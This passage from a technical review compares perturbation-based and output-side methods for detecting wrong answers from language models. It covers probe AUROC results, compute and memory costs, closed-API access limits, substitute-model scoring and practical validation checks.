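Perturbing weights or activations requires access to the model's internals. If those internals contain little information about errors beyond what the output shows, there is less reason to expect perturbing them to help much. Liang and colleagues measured how much of this information the internals contain by training small classifiers, called probes, to predict whether an answer is correct.

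They took information from four points in the computation:

1. the separate updates that attention heads and feed-forward networks add to the hidden state
2. the hidden state itself
3. the token probabilities
4. the meanings of the greedy answer and 20 sampled answers

The probe for token probabilities also receives the sampled meanings, the probe for hidden states also receives both of these, and the probe for component updates receives all four kinds of features. The internal features come from one ordinary run over the greedy answer. The table gives AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. PopQA is another set of short factual questions.

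| Innermost information | TriviaQA, Qwen | TriviaQA, Llama | PopQA, Qwen | PopQA, Llama | MMLU, Qwen | MMLU, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component updates | 0.910 | 0.900 | 0.960 | 0.913 | 0.807 | 0.775 |
| Hidden states | 0.908 | 0.899 | 0.965 | 0.907 | 0.807 | 0.774 |
| Token probabilities | 0.884 | 0.894 | 0.929 | 0.899 | 0.803 | 0.773 |
| Sampled meanings | 0.871 | 0.882 | 0.922 | 0.893 | 0.796 | 0.768 |

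On TriviaQA, giving a probe everything inside the Qwen model as well as the sampled meanings raises its score by 0.039. The gain is 0.018 for Llama and 0.017 for the base Qwen model, which had no instruction training. On MMLU, the gain is at most 0.011. A multiple-choice answer is one letter, so sampling cannot produce different wordings of the same meaning, and the token probabilities and the sampled meanings contain almost the same information.

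The bottom row is a strong baseline because it already uses 21 answers per question. Someone who cannot generate 20 samples might gain more from the hidden states, but the nested design does not measure this. On PopQA, adding the component updates slightly lowered the Qwen probe's score, so the figures also depend on how well a simple probe can use thousands of extra features.

Liang and colleagues then kept only the questions on which the Qwen model was most confident. Every probe became less accurate, but on the open-ended questions the gaps between the four sources grew, and the hidden state helped most with confident errors. Output-side scores tend to miss these errors, so internal access may be more useful for detecting them than the averages suggest.

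The researchers also compared the probes with existing scores that need no labels. No score did better than the probe at the same point, and most did worse. Semantic entropy did almost as well as the probe on the sampled meanings. INSIDE, a score that measures how much the hidden states of the sampled answers differ, did about as well as guessing on MMLU, where the samples had nearly identical hidden states.

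This experiment measures how much information the model's unperturbed activations hold. It doesn't test perturbation or set an upper limit on what perturbation could add. Running the model again with altered weights produces new activations, and a probe that reads only the original ones may not be able to predict how they would change.

CCPS uses only the final hidden state and the output matrix, so a good enough probe on that state could match it. CCPS had an AUROC of 0.771 on MMLU with Llama-3.1-8B, and the probes of Liang and colleagues reached between 0.768 and 0.775 with the same model. The two tests differ in their training data and other details, so the similar scores only suggest that perturbing the hidden state reveals little that sampled answers could not.

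### Short answers and multiple choice

On short factual questions, perturbation has added little to ordinary sampling. The fairest evidence comes from Liu and colleagues, whose activation noise raised AUROC on TriviaQA by an average of 0.011 with the same number of samples. In Ou and colleagues' benchmark, replacing semantic entropy with Deg raised AUROC by 0.018 for direct answers and 0.031 with reasoning, without changing the model. The two studies used different models, so their gains are not strictly comparable, but how researchers measure agreement seems to matter at least as much as the noise. Researchers could also combine the two changes.

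On multiple-choice questions, perturbation mostly matches temperature scaling or the entropy of a single prediction, although activation noise gave a small gain on commonsense questions. The clearest exception is that BLoB and TFB were better calibrated on logic problems drawn as circuits. CCPS still needs to be compared with temperature scaling applied to the answer letters' probabilities and fitted on the same labelled questions.

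### Multi-step mathematics

The case for perturbation is strongest in mathematics. Activation noise detected wrong answers better than ordinary sampling did with the same number of samples. Weight noise slightly improved the choice among candidate solutions but was not clearly better than summed log-probability at detecting wrong ones.

AUROCs from different papers are not reliable for ranking these methods. TokUR's aleatoric score had an AUROC of 0.750 on GSM8K with Llama-3.2-1B, and Deg had 0.670 on the same questions and model in the benchmark of Ou and colleagues. But sequence probability, which involves no noise, had 0.737 in TokUR's paper and only 0.591 in the benchmark. That difference of 0.146 for the same score is larger than TokUR's apparent lead of 0.080 over Deg. In the benchmark, the model solved only about 6 per cent of the problems even after reasoning, so the prompts, the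 version of the model or the marking may have differed between the two papers.

A useful test would score the same solutions with TokUR, activation noise, Deg and BSDetector, using the same number of runs for each. Neither the benchmark nor the probe experiment does this. The test should include BSDetector because it had the highest average on GSM8K in the table, so a perturbation method that beats only semantic entropy or token entropy has not beaten the best output-side score.

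Perturbation has a clearer advantage at finding the first wrong step in a solution, as Wen and colleagues showed with their directed embedding push. Deg and EigV, in the form tested, give one score to a whole question, so they cannot locate a wrong step. The relevant comparison is with methods that score individual steps, such as CCP, which performed almost as well as the embedding push when both were tested on Qwen.

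### Long text and long reasoning

In long factual text, the evidence favours output-side methods. Graph Uncertainty clearly beat the directed push on biographies, and TokUR's epistemic score also failed on this kind of text. The comparison with Graph Uncertainty is uneven, because it uses several generated texts while the push needs only two passes over one text. But extra runs alone would probably not bring the push level with Graph Uncertainty, because random embedding noise did slightly worse than the push even with 20 draws.

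It is unclear whether perturbation can tell a right final answer from a wrong one after long reasoning, or whether it can do so better than comparing a few complete answers. For their reasoning runs, Ou and colleagues prompted an ordinary small model to work step by step. Models trained to reason can write thousands of tokens, and they may correct an early mistake before giving the final answer. A noisy copy might disagree with a step the model later abandons, which would raise the uncertainty score even if the final answer were right. Wen and colleagues tested two newer models on long responses, but only to locate the wrong steps.

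## What do the methods cost, and what access do they need?

Perturbing a model takes extra computation and usually requires access that only someone with the model's weights has. Ou and colleagues call a method black-box if it uses only the generated text, and white-box if it uses anything more, such as token probabilities or the weights. They rate the computation a method needs as low for at most one extra call to the model, medium for several calls, and high for training or for maintaining several models.

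These classes are too coarse for choosing a perturbation method. Token entropy and TokUR would both count as white-box, but a closed model's interface may return the token probabilities needed for token entropy and will not let a customer add the weight noise needed for TokUR. The survey also rates SPUQ as low-cost, although SPUQ generates several answers and so fits the survey's definition of medium-cost.

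The table below lists the requirements separately. "Labels" are answers marked right or wrong. In a rescoring run, the model computes the probability of each token in an existing answer.

| Method | What the user must read or change | Training or labels | Extra runs per answer | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability, token entropy | Read token probabilities | None | None | None |
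| Stated confidence, P(True) | Read text; P(True) also needs one token probability | None | One short reply | Negligible |
| Semantic entropy, Deg, EigV | Read text; some versions use token probabilities | None | About 10 new answers | A classifier that compares answers |
| SPUQ | Read text; change prompt and temperature | 30 labelled questions to set the temperature | Several new answers | None |
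| Breaking temperature | Read text; change temperature | The correct answer | 100 new answers | None |
| Second copy at lower precision | Change weights; read token probabilities | Labels to choose the precision | 1 rescoring run | A second set of weights |
| TokUR | Change weights; read token probabilities | Labels to set the noise | 2 rescoring runs | A few megabytes per noise draw |
| Ensemble of LoRA adapters | Change weights | Training for every adapter | 3 to 10 runs | One adapter per member |
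| Laplace-LoRA | Read weights and gradients | A trained adapter and its training data | 1 forward and 1 backward pass | Very large |
| BLoB, ScalaBL | Change weights | Training with noise | 10 runs | Extra adapter parameters |
| TFB | Change weights | A trained adapter and some unlabelled questions | 10 runs | One noise draw |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Change activations | Training with dropout | 10 to 20 runs | Negligible |
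| FLUE | Read hidden states | A trained scoring network | None | A small network |
| Activation noise | Change activations | Labels to set the noise | 10 new answers | Stored keys and values for each answer |
| Random embedding noise | Change embeddings; read token probabilities | None at the default strength | 20 rescoring runs | Negligible if run in turn |
| Directed embedding push | Change embeddings; read gradients | None at the default strength | 2 forward passes and 1 backward pass | Activations kept for the backward pass |
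| Gradient score of Liew and colleagues | Change embeddings; read gradients | None | 2 rescoring runs with gradients | Gradients of the last layer |
| CCPS | Read final hidden states and the output matrix | About 18,600 labelled answers | None through the whole model | A small classifier |
| Hidden-state probes | Read hidden states | Labels | None | A small classifier |
| Hidden-state score of Bu and colleagues | Read hidden states and attention | None | None | Negligible |

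### Ten perturbations of one answer

Suppose a user sends Llama-3.1-8B a 200-token prompt and gets a 500-token answer. The model processes the prompt in one pass because all its tokens are available at the start. It then needs about one pass for each token of the answer, since it cannot process a token it has not yet generated. Rescoring takes only one pass per noisy copy of the model, because the answer already exists and the copy can process all 700 tokens together.

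| Procedure | Tokens the whole model processes | Passes that must follow one another |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary answer | 700 | 500 |
| Ten ordinary samples in one batch | 5,200 | 500 |
| Ten answers from ten noisy models, in one batch | 7,000 | 500 |
| Ten answers from ten noisy models, in turn | 7,000 | 5,000 |
| One answer, rescored by ten noisy models in turn | 7,700 | 510 |
| One answer, final hidden states moved ten times | 700 | 500 |

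Ten ordinary samples can share one reading of the prompt, but ten noisy models each have to read it themselves.

Rescoring involves slightly more arithmetic than generating ten answers, but it can take far less time. At each generation step, the processor reads all the weights from its memory, about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. An Nvidia A100, a data-centre graphics processor, reads about 2 terabytes per second, so a step takes at least 8 milliseconds and the answer at least 4 seconds. A rescoring run reads the weights once for all 700 tokens. Its arithmetic, about 11 trillion operations, would take 0.04 seconds at the A100's peak speed. Ten rescoring runs would add about 0.4 seconds to the 4 seconds needed to generate the answer, while generating ten answers one after another would take 40 seconds. Real systems are slower than these ideal figures, but rescoring is still much faster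 than generating ten answers.

Generating the ten answers in one batch also brings the time back to about 4 seconds, because each time the processor reads the weights, it uses them for all ten. This works well on an idle processor, but on a busy server the ten answers take up ten places in the batch that could have gone to other users' requests.

Changing only the final hidden state takes much less work. The output matrix of Llama-3.1-8B holds about 6.5 per cent of the model's parameters, and no other part of the model has to run again. CCPS needs one multiplication by this matrix to find its direction d. Because the output layer is linear, one more multiplication gives the logits at every distance ε:

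logits at h + εd = logits at h + ε × (output matrix × d)

Using ten distances therefore takes little more computation than using one. For 500 tokens, the two multiplications take about as much computation as running the whole model on 65 tokens. Khanmohammadi and colleagues describe CCPS as lightweight, which is fair for scoring an answer, but collecting and marking the training answers takes more work.

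The directed embedding push takes an intermediate amount of compute. Besides its backward pass and forward pass, it needs the activations from an earlier forward pass. Text-generation software normally discards these, so the system has to run the model over the answer again to recover them. The three passes together take about as much compute as three rescoring runs.

### When noisy copies can share a batch

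Copies of a model with different activation noise can easily run in one batch. Low-rank weight noise like TokUR's can also be batched, although Liu and colleagues argue that changing the weights directly would require a separate pass for each copy. All the copies can compute W₀h together, and each can then add its own small correction, U′(εᵀh). For one query matrix, the correction takes about 66,000 multiplications per token, compared with 16.8 million for W₀h. A server can use the same method to run many LoRA adapters on one base model.

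Batching does not solve the problem of stored keys and values. Each attention layer in a transformer computes two vectors for every token, a key and a value, which it uses when processing later tokens. The model stores them to avoid reprocessing the prompt at every step. A noisy copy computes different keys and values, so those stored by the original model do not match its own.

Each copy therefore needs its own store of keys and values. For Llama-3.1-8B at 16-bit precision, this takes about 131 kilobytes per token, or 92 megabytes for the 700 tokens in the example. Ten copies generating in one batch need 0.92 gigabytes, compared with 0.68 for ten ordinary samples that share the prompt's keys and values. Rescoring with one copy at a time avoids holding ten stores at once, but a method that compares whole token distributions may also have to keep those distributions in memory. With a vocabulary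 of about 128,000 tokens, the probabilities for one 500-token answer take up 256 megabytes at 32 bits each, unless the program processes the answer in sections.

Long prompts make the difference much larger. With a 20,000-token prompt, generating ten ordinary samples of 500 tokens each requires processing 25,000 tokens, compared with 205,000 for ten noisy models.

Adding noise only to the upper layers saves some of this work, because the lower layers compute the same values in every copy. Liu and colleagues perturb layers 20 to 32 of a 32-layer model, so ten copies could share the first 19 layers' work on the prompt and process it with less than half the computation of ten separate passes. Limiting the noise to the upper layers may make detection slightly worse. In a test on commonsense questions with a Llama 2 model, AUROC was 0.676 without noise, 0.691 with noise in the upper layers and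 0.707 with noise in all layers.

If fresh noise is drawn for every token, following TokUR's formula exactly would require each copy to reread the entire preceding text with each new set of weights. For the 500-token answer, each copy would process about 225,000 tokens instead of 700. Storing the keys and values from earlier tokens avoids the rereading, but each prediction then mixes several noise draws.

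### Measured times and memory

Liu and colleagues ran their experiments on A100 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory and noticed no extra delay from the noise. They compared sampling with noise to sampling without it, so a user who currently generates one answer would still have to generate ten. They added the noise with pyvene, an open-source library for changing a model's activations.

Zhang and colleagues built a version of TokUR for vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models efficiently. They still list the need to draw noise repeatedly as an obstacle to real-time use, and say that the high variance of the estimates remains unsolved. Drawing noise more times should reduce the variance but would also increase the delay.

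ScalaBL adds far fewer parameters than BLoB but saves very little memory when the model answers questions. In Samplawski and colleagues' ScalaBL paper, BLoB added 1.6 million parameters to an adapter for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. These take up about 6.5 megabytes, while the frozen model takes up about 14 gigabytes. Samplawski and colleagues also acknowledge that averaging predictions takes as long with ScalaBL as with BLoB.

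Memory seriously limits Laplace-LoRA. With the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, it did not fit on an 80-gigabyte A100, even with 8-bit weights and one question at a time. Sampling methods can run their copies one at a time, and Samplawski and colleagues found in their benchmark that ten passes run this way need no more peak memory than a single adapter.

Output-side methods can also require computation that is easy to overlook. Deg compares every pair of answers in both directions, so ten answers require 90 comparisons by a separate classifier. The texts are short and the classifier is small, but the system still has to load and run it.

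### What a closed model's interface allows

The developer of a closed model can use every method in the table, but a customer is limited to the features its interface exposes. These vary by provider and model, and providers can add or withdraw them, so the current documentation for the exact model version is the place to check.

If the interface returns only text, a customer can compare sampled answers, ask for a stated confidence or reword the prompt. A customer who can also set the temperature can use SPUQ or measure the breaking temperature. If the provider fixes the temperature, repeated answers still show how consistent the model is at that setting.

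Access to token probabilities helps, but an interface may return them for only a few of the most likely tokens. Sequence probability requires only the probabilities of the chosen tokens, but token entropy requires those of every possible token. Suppose the five most likely tokens have a combined probability of 0.9. The other tokens add 0.23 nats to the entropy if one token has the remaining 0.1, but 1.38 nats if 100,000 tokens share it equally.

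An interface may return probabilities only for text the model has just generated, in which case a customer cannot rescore a fixed answer after changing the prompt. If the provider hides the model's reasoning, the customer cannot score individual steps but can still compare final answers.

Customers without direct access to a model's weights can change them indirectly through a fine-tuning service. A customer could order an ensemble of fine-tuned versions, trained with different random seeds or examples, and compare their answers. The customer would have to pay for every training run and for every model's answers.

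### Scoring with a substitute model

Someone who cannot perturb a closed model could give its answer to an open model, add noise to the open model, and measure how much the probabilities it assigns to the answer change. The score would describe the open model's uncertainty about that answer, so it would not show whether the closed model's answer is stable.

A small open model may be uncertain about a large model's correct answer if the answer depends on an obscure fact that only the large model learned. It may be confident in a wrong answer if both models learned the same misconception. Unfamiliar wording can also lower the open model's probabilities, even if it would give the same answer in different words.

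Suppose a closed model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. The open model's uncertainty is high for 35 of the correct answers and 15 of the 20 wrong ones. Flagging these 50 answers would catch 75 per cent of the errors, but only 30 per cent of the flagged answers would be wrong. That is better than the 20 per cent expected from checking answers at random. However, a user who read the flag as a measure of the closed model's own uncertainty would be misled in most cases.

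Tan and colleagues' probe on another model's hidden states showed that a second model can still be a useful checker. Their result supports using the second model as a source of different knowledge, but not as a substitute for the first model's internals.

Researchers could test whether an open model can stand in for a closed one by taking two open models and treating one as closed. They would score that model's answers by perturbing both models, then measure how closely the two sets of scores agree. The scores could correlate highly just because the same questions are hard for both models, so the test should also compare answers to questions of similar difficulty.

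### Choosing a method

It makes sense to start with the score that takes the least compute, given the available access, and to add perturbation only if it improves on that score. The table lists suggested starting points for common tasks.

| Task | First score to try | Perturbation to test, with access to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Short factual answers | Deg over several samples | Activation noise with the same number of samples |
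| Multiple choice | Temperature scaling of the answer letters' probabilities | BLoB, if the model needs fine-tuning and later questions may look different |
| Right or wrong answers in mathematics | BSDetector or Deg; summed log-probability if there is time for only one answer | Activation noise; TokUR if the answer must stay fixed |
| Finding the first wrong step | CCP | Directed embedding push |
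| Long factual text | Graph Uncertainty | None has a clear advantage |

A hidden-state probe is a strong alternative when many labelled answers are available but there is little time to process each new one. CCPS has similar requirements, so the two should be compared on the same labelled answers.

### Checks to run first

The first check is whether the noisy model can still do the task. With Llama 2 7B on GSM8K, Liu and colleagues measured 23.6 per cent accuracy without noise and 24.1 per cent with it, a difference of about six questions. A large drop in accuracy would suggest that the noise is damaging the model's general ability. This check also matters for rescoring methods, even though the unperturbed model writes the answer. It can be done by having the noisy copies answer a small set of questions.

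The next step is to run a baseline with the noise set to zero and the same number of runs. For sampling methods, this is ordinary sampling. For rescoring methods, the disagreement between copies should be zero, so it is more useful to compare them with the original model's token entropy and log-probability. The identical copies are still worth running, because processors can round numbers differently when the batch size changes. Disagreement caused by the noise has to be well above any that appears without it.

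A score that adds up uncertainty over tokens should separate right from wrong answers better than token count does, and should still separate them among answers of similar length. A simple way to test the second is to sort the answers into five groups by length and calculate AUROC within each group.

A system that flags answers also needs a threshold, which AUROC does not provide. The threshold should come from one set of labelled answers and the reported error rate from another. The second set needs enough wrong answers for a precise estimate. If it has 40 and the system flags 32 of them, the measured detection rate of 80 per cent has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

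Both sets should also resemble the questions the system will face. In Zhang and colleagues' test on mathematics questions of graded difficulty, TokUR's scores rose as the questions became harder, while AUROC tended to fall. A threshold chosen on easy questions would therefore flag more answers to hard ones, including more correct answers. A new model version, prompt or numerical precision can also shift the scores, so each change requires a new threshold.
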